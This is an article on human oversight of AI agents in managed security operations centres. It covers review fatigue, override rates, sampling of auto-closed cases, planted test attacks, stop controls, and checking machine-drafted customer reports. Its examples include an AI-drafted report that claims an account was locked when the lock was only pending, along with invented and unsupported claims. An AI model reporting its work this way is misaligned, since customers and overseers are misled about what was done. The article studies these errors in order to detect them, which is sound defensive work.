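An analyst at a managed SOC made the same argument to Thurner and colleagues, asking, "How many people can still read a conventional map nowadays?" The analyst expected a generation of analysts who could not work without the model. Others had seen benefits for training. At one company with high staff turnover, a language-model tool generated exercises and tests for new employees, and the company's security chief said people now learned the job much faster. Neither account includes a test of how analysts perform when the tool is off.

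A small result in Bono's trial suggests that recent practice matters. Analysts with up to a year's experience caught 8 to 9 percentage points more of the malicious emails than the others did. Bono thinks this is probably because juniors spend more of their day on reported phishing. Senior staff may therefore not always be better reviewers. The result also fits Bainbridge's argument, since the seniors may have lost some skill at a task they had handed to somebody else.

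Alert fatigue, the exhaustion and inattention caused by too many alerts, makes both problems worse. Earlier studies reviewed by Thurner and colleagues link burnout to heavy workloads, poor management support and many false alarms. In one of those studies, however, participants were less troubled by false alarms than by managers who cared about metrics while analysts needed usable tools. An agent may reduce the number of alerts that people see, but that won't help much if their manager then measures them by approvals per hour.

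### 417 hours to catch 60 mistakes

Suppose a provider's agent proposes 5,000 actions a month and 2% of them are wrong (these numbers are invented). Reviewing all 5,000 at five minutes each takes about 417 hours, or nearly three full-time analysts. If the reviewers catch 60% of the 100 wrong actions, they spend about seven hours for each mistake they catch, and 40 wrong actions still go through.

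Now suppose a manager cuts the time per review to one minute and the catch rate falls to 30%. Reviewers then spend only 83 hours in total but let 70 wrong actions through. Each mistake they catch now takes less than three hours of review, so the hurried review looks more efficient, and a manager who sees the hours but not the 70 missed mistakes has good reason to keep it.

Reviewers also reject correct actions. In Bono's trial, analysts rejected 12% of the agent's correct "malicious" verdicts. At that rate, the reviewers in this example would reject 588 of the 4,900 correct actions. The real number would probably be lower, because Bono's analysts expected one "malicious" verdict in five to be wrong, and these reviewers would learn to expect one in fifty. But even a 2% rate would mean 98 wrongful rejections, more than the 60 mistakes they caught, and some of those rejections would let an intruder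 continue.

The figures also show why a provider's override rate, the share of proposals that reviewers reject or change, is hard to interpret. With 60 rightful and 98 wrongful rejections, the rate is about 3%. A team that caught all 100 errors and rejected 58 correct actions would have the same rate. A reviewer who approved everything without reading it would have a rate of zero and still be right 98% of the time.

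Agreement between analysts and an agent is also a poor measure of accuracy. Banstola and colleagues do not treat the analysts in their university SOC as independent judges of the agent, because its reasoning had influenced them. The analysts also chose which alerts to give it. When a provider advertises how often its staff confirm the agent's verdicts, the figure is affected by at least the agent's influence on those staff, and it may rise simply because they have stopped checking.

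Most of the practitioners in Thurner and colleagues' study wanted language models to err towards false alarms and leave the final check to people. This makes sense for a single alert, since a missed attack usually does more harm than an unnecessary review. But across a whole queue, it depends on reviewers having enough time and attention. If the cautious agent proposed 10,000 actions instead of 5,000, the same three analysts would have two and a half minutes for each.

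### Do explanations help?

Many practitioners want an agent to show its reasoning and sources so that they can verify its conclusions. Thurner and colleagues heard from an engineer at a managed provider who, in a critical environment, wants to check the facts and ask whether the decision makes sense. Without an explanation, a reviewer has to repeat the investigation or take the conclusion on trust.

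Other participants doubted that explanations help reviewers catch mistakes. One analyst said that a model's source citations are not always reliable. An engineer warned that a model "can provide a persuasive argument even when it is incorrect", so an explanation might make reviewers trust the model more when it is wrong.

Bono's trial gives the doubters some support. The explanations attached to the planted errors were fluent and fitted the emails, and analysts missed far more phishing with them than without them. But the analysts saw the verdict and could also read the explanation, so the trial can't show which of the two misled them. They might have missed just as much phishing if they had seen only the "not malicious" verdict.

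Research outside security could reconcile the two positions. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. An explanation is therefore more likely to help if it gives the reviewer something quick to check.

For the accountant's foreign sign-in, an agent might write that the activity "is consistent with legitimate travel and shows no signs of compromise". An analyst could verify this reasonable-sounding claim only by redoing the investigation. If the agent instead writes that the IP address belongs to the company's VPN and links to the entry in the customer's network list, the analyst can check the claim in ten seconds and reject the verdict if the entry is missing.

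The sample explanations in Bono's paper differ in a similar way. The one for a malicious email describes a fake DocuSign notification with a link to a domain that isn't DocuSign's, which an analyst can look at. The one for a harmless email mostly reports that the analysis found no evidence of phishing and that the message resembles a normal newsletter, and it's hard for an analyst to check that evidence is absent. That difficulty may partly explain why wrong "not malicious" verdicts were so persuasive, though the trial was not designed to test it.

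Explanations also fail when analysts lack time to read them. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which analysts made little use of a deployed explainable-AI tool and were no more accurate with it. It also cites research in which generic explanations failed to meet analysts' needs under time pressure. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) reports that few studies have examined how trust signals affect analysts' decisions to escalate.

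### When the wait costs more than the mistake

All of this assumes that catching a mistake is worth delaying the response. The analyst who preferred wrongly locking an account to responding late would disagree in routine cases, because an administrator can unlock the account the next day.

The cost rule for approvals supports this view when an agent is usually right. If 98% of proposed lockouts are correct, waiting for a reviewer who catches every error saves money only if a wrongful lockout costs more than 49 times as much as a delayed response to a real attack. If the reviewer catches 60% of the errors, the threshold rises to about 82 times. At that catch rate, if a wrongful lockout costs $200, acting before review is cheaper whenever delay during a real attack costs more than about $2.50 on average. An intruder with a few extra minutes in a mailbox can easily do more damage than that,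 and the comparison leaves out the reviewer's wages.

The 98% has to hold for the kind of action in question, though. An agent might be right about 99% of office accounts and 70% of service accounts, a difference that wouldn't show in the average. Correcting a mistake the next day can also be too late for a hospital pharmacist or someone with a bid due at midnight. The analyst who made the argument works in an in-house SOC, where reaching an administrator is presumably easier than it is for a provider calling a customer at night. The analyst who considered automated actions too risky works in a managed SOC. Their circumstances may explain some of the disagreement, though two people are too few to establish a pattern.

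If the argument holds for 4,500 of the 5,000 monthly actions, letting those run without approval would free 375 hours a month. The same three analysts could then spend 50 minutes on each of the remaining 500.

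## How should review be organised so that it finds errors?

If most actions run without approval, someone still has to choose which ones do and notice when that choice was wrong. A careful provider starts with a trial in which the agent can't change anything, grants permissions in small steps, and keeps checking the cases that no person saw. Researchers have tested only parts of this procedure. Ndichu and colleagues graded 87 studies of alert screening by the quality of their evidence and found that only a small subset came from working SOCs. The evidence for the other parts is mostly what providers report doing or recommend.

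### A trial without power to act

Before launch, the agent should investigate live alerts with read-only access while analysts handle the same alerts as usual. Providers call this shadow mode, and CyberNX, a managed provider, recommends it before any agent is allowed to act on a live system. At the university SOC, the two researchers first used their agent on their own tickets, then offered it only to analysts whom the managers considered experienced, because novices were more likely to overlook its errors.

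Analysts in such a trial should record their own verdict before they see the agent's, because a verdict reached after reading the agent's work is hardly independent. In an earlier test in the same SOC, Banstola and colleagues worked through eight tickets twice, once by hand and once with the agent. Manual work averaged about 16 minutes per ticket when it came first, but about ten when they had already seen the agent's investigation. Eight tickets are too few to measure this effect precisely.

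The usual score for a trial is agreement, the share of alerts on which agent and analyst reach the same verdict. This score can be misleadingly high when nearly all alerts are harmless. If each calls 98% of alerts harmless, they would agree about 96% of the time even if they chose those alerts at random, because 0.98² + 0.02² = 0.9608. An agreement of 97% is then barely better than chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it is (0.97 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.23, where 1 is perfect agreement.

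Kappa measures agreement between the agent and the analysts, so it doesn't reveal errors they share. Suppose a trial contains 20 real attacks, the agent misses six, and the analysts miss four of the same six. A reviewer who checks only the disagreements will find two of the agent's six misses. Shared misses are likely because the agent and the analysts read the same logs and may follow the same rules of thumb. A senior analyst should reinvestigate every disagreement, plus a random sample of the alerts that both called harmless.

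A disagreement between the agent and an analyst does not show that the agent was wrong. Banstola and colleagues compared the agent's reports with analysts' final reports on 108 tickets, and the verdicts matched on 67%. On seven tickets, the agent labelled the case malicious and the analyst closed it as benign, but the researchers found only one clear error by the agent, which had treated a malware sample mentioned in the alert's reference links as one found on the machine. Five of the other conflicts were over how much an address's clean reputation should count against a matching attack signature. A provider can settle that question with one written rule for both agents and analysts.

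The published counts imply that analysts agreed with all 38 of the agent's benign verdicts. The agent may have been right every time, or its reports may have persuaded the analysts.

Some disagreements point to a bad detection rule. Of the 40 alerts that the agent called uncertain, analysts closed 26 as benign, and 15 of those came from one signature for a tunnelling service that students at the university often use. Retuning that signature would have saved everybody work. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies advise organisations to consider eliminating low-value processes instead of giving them to an agent.

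The hardest part of a trial is collecting enough real attacks. If an alert type brings six a month, collecting 60 takes ten months. Even if the agent catches all 60, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 5%, meaning that an agent that misses 5% of attacks would still catch all 60 about one time in twenty. Using recorded attacks shortens the wait, but the trial still needs enough of them. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* tested models on two sets of alerts with known answers, one containing 50 real attacks and the other five. For a model that caught every attack, the upper bound would be about 6% on the first set and 45% on the second.

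### One alert type and one action at a time

After the trial, a provider can give the agent a narrow permission, such as isolating office laptops at consenting customers when an infostealer has run. Expel's *What is auto remediation?* recommends starting with frequent, low-risk actions, such as killing known malicious programs, and testing them outside production first. Critical Start describes similar limits, with a charter for each agent that lists what it can do, what it cannot do, and what it must hand off.

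The provider can then extend each permission in steps. At first, a person approves every isolation. If the results meet a preset target, the agent acts immediately and a person reviews each case within the hour. Later, people review only a sample. The provider should extend permission to close alerts separately, because an agent that rarely isolates a healthy laptop may still dismiss many real attacks.

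The provider should also decide in advance what will end an agent's permission to act without approval. Suppose the agent isolates 200 laptops a week, and normally four of those isolations (2%) are wrong. A rule that returns the agent to approval mode after nine wrong isolations in a week would trigger by chance in about 2% of weeks. If the error rate tripled, the rule would have about an 85% chance of triggering in the first week. A similar rule for closing alerts has to rely on deliberate checks, since a missed attack doesn't prompt a call to the helpdesk.

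A permission should apply to only one version of the agent. The university SOC's agent received new prompts and a different model during its four months with the analysts, and a commercial agent may change just as often. The old model's record doesn't show how a new model will perform, so the new model should at least be tested on the recorded attacks before it receives any of the old one's permissions.

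The field evidence for gradual introduction concerns acceptance more than accuracy. Hahn and colleagues spent six months in a multinational company's SOC, where they built language-model tools with the staff and introduced them in stages. Practitioners were sceptical at first but came to use the tools regularly. But practitioners also give familiarity as one reason for over-reliance, so growing trust is a poor reason to extend a permission unless the error counts support it.

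### What an approval screen should show

In the accountant's case, where somebody signed in from abroad at 23:40 and added a forwarding rule at 23:52, a good approval request might read:

- Action and target: end all sessions and lock the Microsoft 365 account of one named user. Her laptop stays online.
- Raw evidence: both sign-in records, and the forwarding rule as it appears in her mailbox settings.
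- Evidence against the verdict: the foreign session passed the second login factor. A search for her travel plans returned nothing, so she may still be travelling.
- Who is affected: one accountant, who submits the payroll at nine tomorrow.
- How to undo it: any analyst on shift can unlock the account in minutes, but she will have to sign in again on every device.
- If nobody responds by 23:58: the software ends her sessions, leaves the account unlocked and phones the on-call analyst.

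The software should show the reviewer the action and target copied from the command it is about to run, because a model's description of that command may be wrong. An approval should cover only that command, so an agent approved to lock one account would need a second approval to lock another.

Providing raw evidence has the best support of the measures on this list. Analysts in the university SOC at first would not accept the agent's text summaries of its lookups, although the summaries were correct, and one insisted on repeating every query. Banstola and colleagues then made the software capture a screenshot of each page it consulted. The language model worked only with text, so it could not have invented the images. Analysts used the agent on three tickets in the four weeks before the change and on 105 in the two months after. They kept at least some of the screenshots in 90% of their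 reports.

That result shows what analysts will use, but not that they caught more errors, and a genuine screenshot of a search for the wrong machine would still mislead them. One incident suggests how the evidence could help. The agent named a suspicious web address that wasn't in the alert or any lookup, and the analyst found this out only by asking where it came from. If the screen linked every claim to its record, an analyst could see that an invented address had no link.

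Listing the standard steps that the agent did not propose would help reviewers notice omissions. In the sales manager's case, "sessions still open" would have appeared beside "file quarantined". The best layout is not yet known, and Thurner and colleagues call for experiments that vary the reasoning, citations and confidence indicators that analysts see under time pressure.

### Who should judge, and when

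A reviewer should read the evidence and record a verdict before seeing the agent's when wrongly agreeing with the agent would do serious harm and a few minutes' delay would not. Closing an alert about an administrator's account is one such case. Bono's trial supports this order, since analysts who saw no verdict missed far less phishing than those who saw a wrong one. When ransomware is spreading, the reviewer should see the agent's proposal immediately.

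Tests on software also favour separating the two judgements. Tsegai and colleagues report that the separate judging agent in AIDA corrected 31 wrong proposals and overturned no correct ones, unlike the designs that reviewed their own verdicts. People may not benefit as much from this separation.

A second approver is justified when one decision affects many customers, destroys something, or creates a rule for future cases. At Critical Start, one agent proposes new entries for the registry of known-good behaviour, and a person approves each one. If that person wrongly approves an entry, the registry will discard every matching event, possibly for years. An analyst told Thurner and colleagues that at least two people should approve a playbook before it goes into use. The same rule should apply to registry entries.

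The second approver must also judge independently. If each of two people misses 46% of wrong "harmless" verdicts, as in Bono's trial, and their errors are unrelated, both will miss about 21%. If the second person approves simply because a senior colleague already has, the figure stays near 46%.

The provider should consult the customer when the open question is about the business. For example, a manager can answer "Is your accountant in Spain tonight?", whereas asking "Do you approve containment of incident 4471?" encourages the manager to approve without being able to judge the evidence. The analyst should phone a number already on file, because an intruder may be reading the accountant's email.

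All these reviews need staff with time to spare. In an article published by the Cloud Security Alliance, a practitioner claims that decision quality drops sharply once a team is busy more than about 70% of the time, and cites Kingman's equation. That equation predicts waiting times, not quality, but long waits are also a problem. With ordinary variation in arrivals and workload, the average wait for a single reviewer is roughly the time per review multiplied by u / (1 − u), where u is the share of time the reviewer is busy. If each review takes five minutes, a request waits on average about 12 minutes when the reviewer is busy 70% of the time, and 45 minutes at 90%.

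### Checking auto-closed cases

An approval screen doesn't help with cases that never reach it. UnderDefense's *AI SOC in 500 Real Incidents* (2026) reports that the company's service automatically closes more than 95% of investigations. Someone has to reopen closed cases to find the attacks among them.

Suppose an analyst reinvestigates 300 closed cases chosen at random and finds no missed attacks. If a share p of all closed cases were missed attacks, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the 95% upper bound on p is about 1%, or roughly 3 divided by the sample size. Among 10,000 closed cases, about 100 could therefore still be missed attacks.

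A sample of 300 can also easily miss a problem. If 0.1% of closures are wrong, the chance of finding none of them is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%. Bringing the upper bound on the error rate down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases with no errors found, which is 500 hours of work at ten minutes each.

Attacks are so rare that even these low rates can amount to a large share of them. In the earlier example of 10,000 alerts, the simplest agent design closed eight of the 20 real attacks. A random sample of 300 closures would miss all eight about 78% of the time. A provider could then truthfully report that its quality check found no errors, even though the agent missed 40% of attacks.

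The calculation assumes that the analyst recognises every missed attack in the sample. If analysts see the agent's verdict and catch 54% of its misses, as in Bono's trial, a sample of 300 in which they find no missed attacks gives an upper bound of about 1.8%. If they judge without seeing the verdict and catch 83%, the bound is 1.2%. Hiding the verdict takes little effort and gives a tighter bound from the same sample.

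Providers often state the sample as a percentage. UnderDefense (2026), for example, recommends that Tier 2 analysts review 10 to 20% of the AI's verdicts every week. But the upper bound on the error rate depends mainly on the number of cases reviewed. If reviewers find no errors in 10% of 20,000 closures (2,000 cases), the bound is about 0.15%. With only 200 closures, the same percentage gives 20 cases and a bound of about 14%.

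### How three providers sample

Some providers borrow their review method from factories, where the international standard ISO 2859-1 sets how many items to inspect from a batch and how many defects to accept. Peters and Hencinski (2021), in *How to measure SOC quality*, describe daily checks of Expel's analysts. In their illustrative example, an inspector checks 20 of about 500 alerts against a list and fails the day if more than four have defects. If one alert in five had a defect, the day would still pass about 63% of the time. The same limit of four applies to a sample of three incidents, which therefore cannot fail. If the four was meant as a percentage, as is usual in the standard, the test would be much stricter.

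Through its checks, Expel found that its analysts investigated Amazon cloud alerts inconsistently and that typed reports contained many defects, so it automated parts of the investigations and the reports. Sampling is good at finding common faults like these.

Missed attacks need a stricter limit. In *AQL*, Reynolds explains that at Wirespeed, another security provider, a single missed threat in the sample fails the whole batch. Staff then review every case from that period, and the customer's users receive an email about the error. This policy is unusually open, but it takes effect only if the sample contains a missed threat.

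*AI Analyses in the SOC* (Bortoluzzi, 2026) describes a review system that the managed security provider InfoGuard runs in production. Each week, software picks a random sample of cases, with critical cases much more likely to be chosen, and sends them to reviewers with a mandatory checklist. In Bortoluzzi's method, overlooking a serious incident counts in the highest error class, even if the rest of the case was handled well. Inspection becomes stricter after bad results and lighter after a series of good ones.

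Inspecting less after good results makes sense for common errors but is risky for rare ones. Suppose a provider samples 300 of 10,000 closures a week and samples fewer after five weeks without finding an error. The agent that misses eight of 20 attacks a week would pass all five weeks about 29% of the time. Bortoluzzi doesn't say how many errors InfoGuard's checks find.

Expel's *How does SOC quality management balance speed and accuracy?* proposes having AI grade every case instead of a sample. This should work well for catching missing timestamps or unclear reports. But a grader built on the same model that made the original decision may repeat its mistake when that model missed an attack.

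### Looking where errors are likely

Risk-weighted sampling finds more missed attacks for the same effort. Suppose 10,000 closures include eight missed attacks, six of them among the 1,000 closures that involve an administrator's account, a program that ran before the software stopped it, or searches that returned nothing. A reviewer who checks 250 cases from this group and 50 from the other 9,000 has about an 82% chance of finding at least one missed attack, compared with 22% for 300 cases chosen at random from all closures.

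The provider then has to weight the results. Each error found in the risky group stands for four, because the reviewer checked a quarter of that group, while each error in the low-risk group stands for 180. Two errors in the first group and none in the second give an estimate of about eight missed attacks in total. Applying the unweighted rate of two in 300 to all the cases would give 67. The reviewer should still check the low-risk group, because the provider may have guessed wrong about where the risk lies. Even fifty clean cases there leave an upper bound of about 6% on the error rate.

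### Planting known attacks

Inserted test cases can measure the share of real attacks that the agent catches, which random samples mostly can't do. The provider changes the names and times in the logs of a past attack, replays them through the normal alert queue, and checks whether the agent escalates the attack. If the agent misses five of 50, its miss rate for such attacks is about 10%, with a 95% range of roughly 3 to 22%. Finding five missed attacks by random sampling could take thousands of reviews.

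The provider can test reviewers the same way, by giving them a case with a deliberately wrong verdict and recording whether they reject it. Code outside the agent must prevent the test from affecting a customer's systems, even if the reviewer approves the action. The provider must also keep the tests out of customer reports and statistics.

Bono's trial showed that planted errors can be used in an experiment to measure how well review works. Their routine use in a SOC is still only a recommendation, and it doesn't appear in the accounts of quality checks at Expel, Wirespeed and InfoGuard. Reviewers may learn to recognise the planted errors, and an agent that catches every replay of last year's attacks may still miss a new technique.

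### Going back after a confirmed breach

Real breaches let the provider check past decisions against attacks it didn't choose. When a breach is discovered, an analyst should search for every earlier alert about the same accounts, machines and addresses, and find out who or what closed each one. The search should cover other customers too. If the accountant's intruder used one foreign address for three weeks, for example, closed alerts about that address at other companies may be missed attacks that are still in progress.

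This method finds only intrusions that somebody eventually noticed, and it finds them late. The number of misses from last week will look low because most haven't been discovered yet. A fair comparison between January and June counts only the misses discovered within, say, 90 days of each month's end.

### Limits on speed and scale

Even good sampling finds errors only after the action has been taken, so a provider also needs to limit how much damage an agent or a rule can do before anyone reviews it. The simplest limit is a cap on actions per hour, which has to apply to all customers together as well as to each one separately. In the earlier example, a faulty rule isolated two machines at each of 400 customers. A limit of five isolations per customer would never have triggered, while a total limit of 40 would have spared 760 of the 800 machines.

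A cap can also hinder the response to a real emergency, such as ransomware spreading through 60 machines at one company. Reaching the cap should therefore page an analyst who can immediately raise it for that customer. An attacker might also set off false alarms to use up the allowance, which is another reason to keep the total limit separate from each customer's limit.

Releasing a new rule or agent version to eight of the 400 customers first would have limited the damage to 16 machines. But if a fault affects only one customer in 50, a random group of eight will include no affected customers about 85% of the time, so the first group should include customers with unusual systems. When a rule is too urgent to release in stages, the provider can briefly run it everywhere without letting it act, and count the actions it would have taken. If it would have isolated machines at 380 unrelated companies,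 a person should review it before the provider lets it act.

A stop control halts automated actions for one customer, one type of action or the whole service. It should revoke the agent's credentials or block its commands, not just tell the agent to stop. Any analyst on shift should be able to use it without finding a manager. The provider also needs a plan for the next hour, when every alert the agent would have handled goes to people.

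Staff should also practise reversing automated actions. A useful drill isolates test machines at several customers and measures how long it takes to bring them all back online, once with the normal console and once without it. CyberNX recommends that every automated action be reversible. In ITPro's *The human-on-the-loop advantage for MSSPs*, the head of a company that sells such training argues that customers will expect proof of how quickly analysts can intervene. The case for these limits rests on past failures and simple arithmetic, since none of these sources reports a controlled test of them.

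### Which measures reveal nominal review

Nominal review means that a person clicks "approve" without checking. Four measures can raise the suspicion, but each has an innocent explanation.

| Measure | Warning sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Almost no rejections for weeks | A very accurate agent produces the same figure |
| Time per approval | Many approvals within a few seconds | A clear screen can make ten seconds enough |
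| Reversals | None, despite thousands of actions | Errors may be rare, or customers may not have complained |
| Late-discovered misses | Reviewed cases later turn out to be attacks | The count rises when the provider searches harder |

Override rates need to be broken down by verdict. In the university SOC, analysts deleted the agent's recommended action on 34 of 108 tickets, which suggests active review. But the 38 tickets with benign verdicts had no recommended action to delete, so the override rate can't show whether anyone checked them. Two of the 34 deletions also weren't disagreements, because someone had already taken the action.

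Ticket times are just as easy to misread. In the same study, tickets stayed open for between 2.2 minutes and about five days, with a median of 11.5 minutes, because the clock kept running while people handled other alerts and after shifts ended. An average would mostly measure these interruptions. The share of very short approvals is more useful, at least until reviewers learn that a manager is tracking it and start waiting before they click approve.

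The catch rate on planted errors is harder to misread, because the provider knows the right answers. Suppose one team rejects 1% of proposals, takes 20 seconds on each, and catches 18 of 20 planted errors. Another rejects 5%, takes four minutes on each, and catches only nine of the 20. The second team needs help, even though its rejection rate and review time make it look more diligent.

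## Who checks the reports that customers receive?

Customers see reports, but rarely an approval queue or a quality sample. A small company without security staff may have no other account of what an intruder did. An error in the report can lead the customer to a bad decision even if the provider handled the attack well.

### What customers decide from a report

An incident report covers one case, while a monthly report usually summarizes the alerts, cases, response times and actions, and lists weaknesses the customer still has to fix.

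Okada, Oba and Yanai reviewed 13 public guidelines and interviewed 15 practitioners from eight organisations to find out what makes a good incident report (*LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, 2026). The resulting checklist includes the cause of the event, the systems affected, the effect on the business, the actions taken or recommended, the status of the investigation, and any questions for the customer. Practitioners wanted a clear conclusion with reasons. One complained that reports often list only IP addresses, so the recipient has to investigate again to find out which systems they belong to. Most of the organisations had no written criteria for judging a report.

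Customers use incident reports for at least four decisions:

- Restoring a machine: the customer needs to know which machines the intruder reached, and when, to choose a backup from before the break-in.
- Notifying a regulator: this often depends on whether the intruder could read personal data, and the law may allow little time to find out.
- Telling clients: the customer has to identify which emails were false or whose files the intruder took.
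- Claiming on insurance: an insurer may compare the claim with the provider's dates and list of affected systems, so a mistake could delay payment.

The monthly report matters most when the customer decides whether to renew the contract or where to spend its security budget.

### Why drafting looks safe to automate

When Thurner and colleagues asked practitioners to place uses of language models on a grid of impact and feasibility, they put report writing high on both. One engineer said it was "not an analyst's favorite task", so the quality varied. Another, at the managed provider that moved machine-written report text from testing into production, said analysts spent a lot of time filling in templates and summarising alerts.

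eSentire's analysts asked GPT-4 for help with writing, including rewording incident descriptions and alert summaries. Singh and colleagues found that some asked for several rounds of changes, such as "Make it shorter" and then "Make it sound better". Hovor describes an investigation agent at Sophos that produces a verdict, a summary, a timeline and recommended actions, which together make up most of a customer report.

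Writing a report involves analysis, which many of the same practitioners considered beyond current models. For example, somebody has to establish that an intruder never reached the payroll server before anyone can write that in a report. This makes drafting reports riskier than it looks, even though a draft cannot isolate a server and an analyst can correct it before anyone else reads it.

Even editing a report only for style can change what it claims. If an analyst writes that an intruder "may have opened the mailbox" and the shorter version reads "opened the mailbox", the report now presents a guess as a finding. The model at eSentire could not check which version was right because it had no access to the logs. The customer usually can't check either, because the provider holds many of the logs.

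### Six kinds of error

The case of the sales manager whose PDF converter stole her session token can illustrate the main errors. Suppose her company is in New York and the attacker opened her mailbox at 10:30 local time.

- An invented detail: the report names a well-known infostealer, though no tool identified the program. The customer's IT staff then search for traces that this program never leaves.
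- An omitted system: the attacker also used her account to open a shared folder, but the report covers only her laptop and mailbox. Nobody checks the folder.
- Too much certainty: the report concludes that no client data left the company, though the provider has no record of what the attacker downloaded. The customer decides not to notify anyone.
- A recommendation reported as done: the agent recommended ending her sessions, and the report lists them as ended. The attacker stays signed in.
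- A wrong time zone: the log records the break-in as 15:30 UTC, and the report prints 15:30 as local time. The customer tells clients that emails sent before then are genuine, although the attacker sent false bank details at 14:00.
- Another customer's data: the agent reuses an earlier report as a model and leaves in a user name from a different company. This breaches that company's confidentiality and sends the reader looking for an employee who doesn't exist.

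Engineers in Thurner and colleagues' study worried about data leaking between customers. The security chief of one managed provider said that each customer has its own server, and that the language-model tools were therefore separated in the same way. The same separation should apply to the sample reports that a provider gives its model.

### How often models make these errors

*Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 on 350 published reports about attack campaigns. The models had to extract facts such as the vulnerabilities and attack methods that each attack group used. Earlier studies had found good results on single sentences or short paragraphs, but these reports averaged about 3,000 words.

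Without example answers, the models missed 10 to 13% of the vulnerabilities and 17 to 26% of the attack methods. Of those they listed, 28 to 33% of the vulnerabilities and 32 to 47% of the attack methods did not belong to the campaign. Mezzi and colleagues think the main cause is that real reports also mention other groups and earlier attacks, which the models confuse with the campaign. An incident file has the same problem when it contains old alerts and background on similar attacks.

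Training the models on examples had mixed effects. Gemini found more of the attack methods (84%, up from 74%) but fewer of the vulnerabilities (63%, down from 90%). For vulnerabilities, GPT-4o's confidence differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 28 percentage points, so a provider could not safely have checked only the low-confidence claims.

All three models date from 2024, and extracting facts from a finished report is a different task from writing one, so the error rates don't measure how well current tools write reports. The gap between short and long texts is still a good reason to test a reporting tool on complete cases.

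In *DeepFaith*, Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert (2026) tested report writing by a language model. They staged attacks on a test network, where defence software estimated the stage of each attack and chose a response. The model then turned the software's output into a short report. The DeepFaith system gives the model this output in fixed fields, compares each claim in the draft with it, and has the model try again if too few claims match.

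With ordinary prompting, 32% of the model's claims had no support in the evidence. DeepFaith reduced this to 8%, or 14% without the final comparison. In a separate analysis of 200 reports, the rate of invented events fell from 21.4% to 6.1%, and the rate of time errors from 25.8% to 11.2%. The paper doesn't specify whether these rates are shares of reports or of claims.

An 8% rate of unsupported claims is still high for a document that a customer may send to an insurer. If each report makes 20 claims, and each claim has an independent 8% chance of lacking support, about 81% of reports will contain at least one unsupported claim.

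DeepFaith's acceptance test is also lenient. It passes a report when at least 80% of the claims match the evidence, and in the paper's worked example it accepts one at 83%. All claims count equally, so a wrong port number lowers the score as much as a wrong statement that the attack is over. A report with one true sentence would score 100%, whatever it left out. The evidence includes the action that the software selected but no separate confirmation that it worked, so the test could accept a claim that an action was completed when it was only recommended.

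The model, LLaMA-2-13B, came out in 2023, and newer models may do better. The researchers judged their system by the same score it uses to reject drafts, which favours it over the alternatives. Fixed templates had the lowest rate of invented events, 5.2%, but left out critical evidence at a rate of 22.5%. For providers, this comparison still suggests using code to fill in times, names and actions, and a model only for the explanation around them.

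Phan and colleagues also report that *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) found that incident summaries written without a person often omitted key details and contained factual errors. Summaries were more reliable when a person took part. Neither Mezzi and colleagues nor Phan and colleagues measured how often one customer's data appears in another's report, which a test with a single network cannot reveal.

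### Checking one paragraph

In the accountant's case, suppose nobody answered the approval request, so the software ended her sessions at 23:58 and left the account unlocked. An agent then drafts this paragraph for her employer:

> At 23:40 on Thursday, an attacker in Spain signed in to your accountant's email account and forwarded her invoices to an outside address. At 23:58, we ended all her sessions and locked the account. The attacker reached no other accounts and saw no payroll data.

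The report reads well, but most of it is wrong or unproven. An analyst checks it by splitting it into claims and looking for the record that supports each one.

| Claim | Record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in at 23:40 | Sign-in log: 22:40 UTC; the company is one hour ahead | Correct, but needs a time zone |
| An attacker in Spain | An address registered in Spain; her manager confirmed by phone that she was at home | Inference |
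| Forwarded her invoices | Someone added a forwarding rule at 23:52; the mail log shows no forwarded messages before an analyst deleted it at 00:20 | Wrong |
| Ended all sessions | Microsoft 365 confirmed this at 23:58 | Correct |
| Locked the account | The command is still waiting for approval | Wrong |
| Reached no other accounts | An analyst searched 12 of the company's 200 accounts | Too broad |
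| Saw no payroll data | The provider receives no records from the payroll system | Unsupported |

The status of each action has to come from the system that carried it out, here Microsoft 365, because "lock account" in the agent's own notes might be a plan, a request or a finished step. Claims that something did not happen need more care, since no log entry can prove them. The analyst has to ask what somebody searched and whether that search would have found the event if it had happened.

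The corrected paragraph is longer:

> At 23:40 local time (22:40 UTC) on Thursday, someone signed in to your accountant's email account from an address registered in Spain. We believe this was an attacker, because her manager confirmed that she was at home. At 23:52, someone added a rule to forward her invoices. We ended her sessions at 23:58 and deleted the rule at 00:20. The mail log shows no forwarded messages before then. Her account is not locked, so the attacker may be able to sign in again. Please tell us now whether to lock it. We checked 12 of your 200 accounts for similar sign-ins and found none. We receive no records from your payroll system, so please check it for access from her account.

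The customer now has two urgent tasks that were not apparent from the first version. Code could have checked the sign-in time and the status of both actions, leaving the analyst to judge the other four claims.

Checking the draft's claims cannot reveal what the draft omits, so the analyst should also go through every account, machine and action in the case file and ask whether it belongs in the report. If a user's laptop ran an unknown program at midnight, for example, the customer needs to know.

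A named analyst should sign the report. The signature gives the customer somebody to call, and it may make the analyst feel more accountable for a draft that software wrote. A signature doesn't prove that the analyst checked anything, so the audit record should show which log entries the analyst opened.

Software can help check a report's wording and structure. Okada and colleagues built MESSALA, which uses a language model to grade reports against their checklist, and they report that its ratings were closer to those of veteran practitioners than earlier methods' ratings were. But MESSALA reads the report without the underlying logs, so it can detect when a conclusion lacks evidence but not when the evidence is false. People also disagree about quality, which is much harder to settle than whether Microsoft 365 locked an account. When a practitioner and a researcher separately applied the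 checklist to ten real reports, they agreed on whether a report met the requirement for only a little over 60% of the items.

### Which reports need a full review?

An analyst should check every claim in a report about a confirmed attack, and in any report that the customer will pass to a regulator, client or insurer. The same applies to any report in which the provider rules out data theft or declares a machine safe to restore. The provider can check only a sample of routine notices that an alert was harmless, as long as it also checks a sample of the verdicts behind them.

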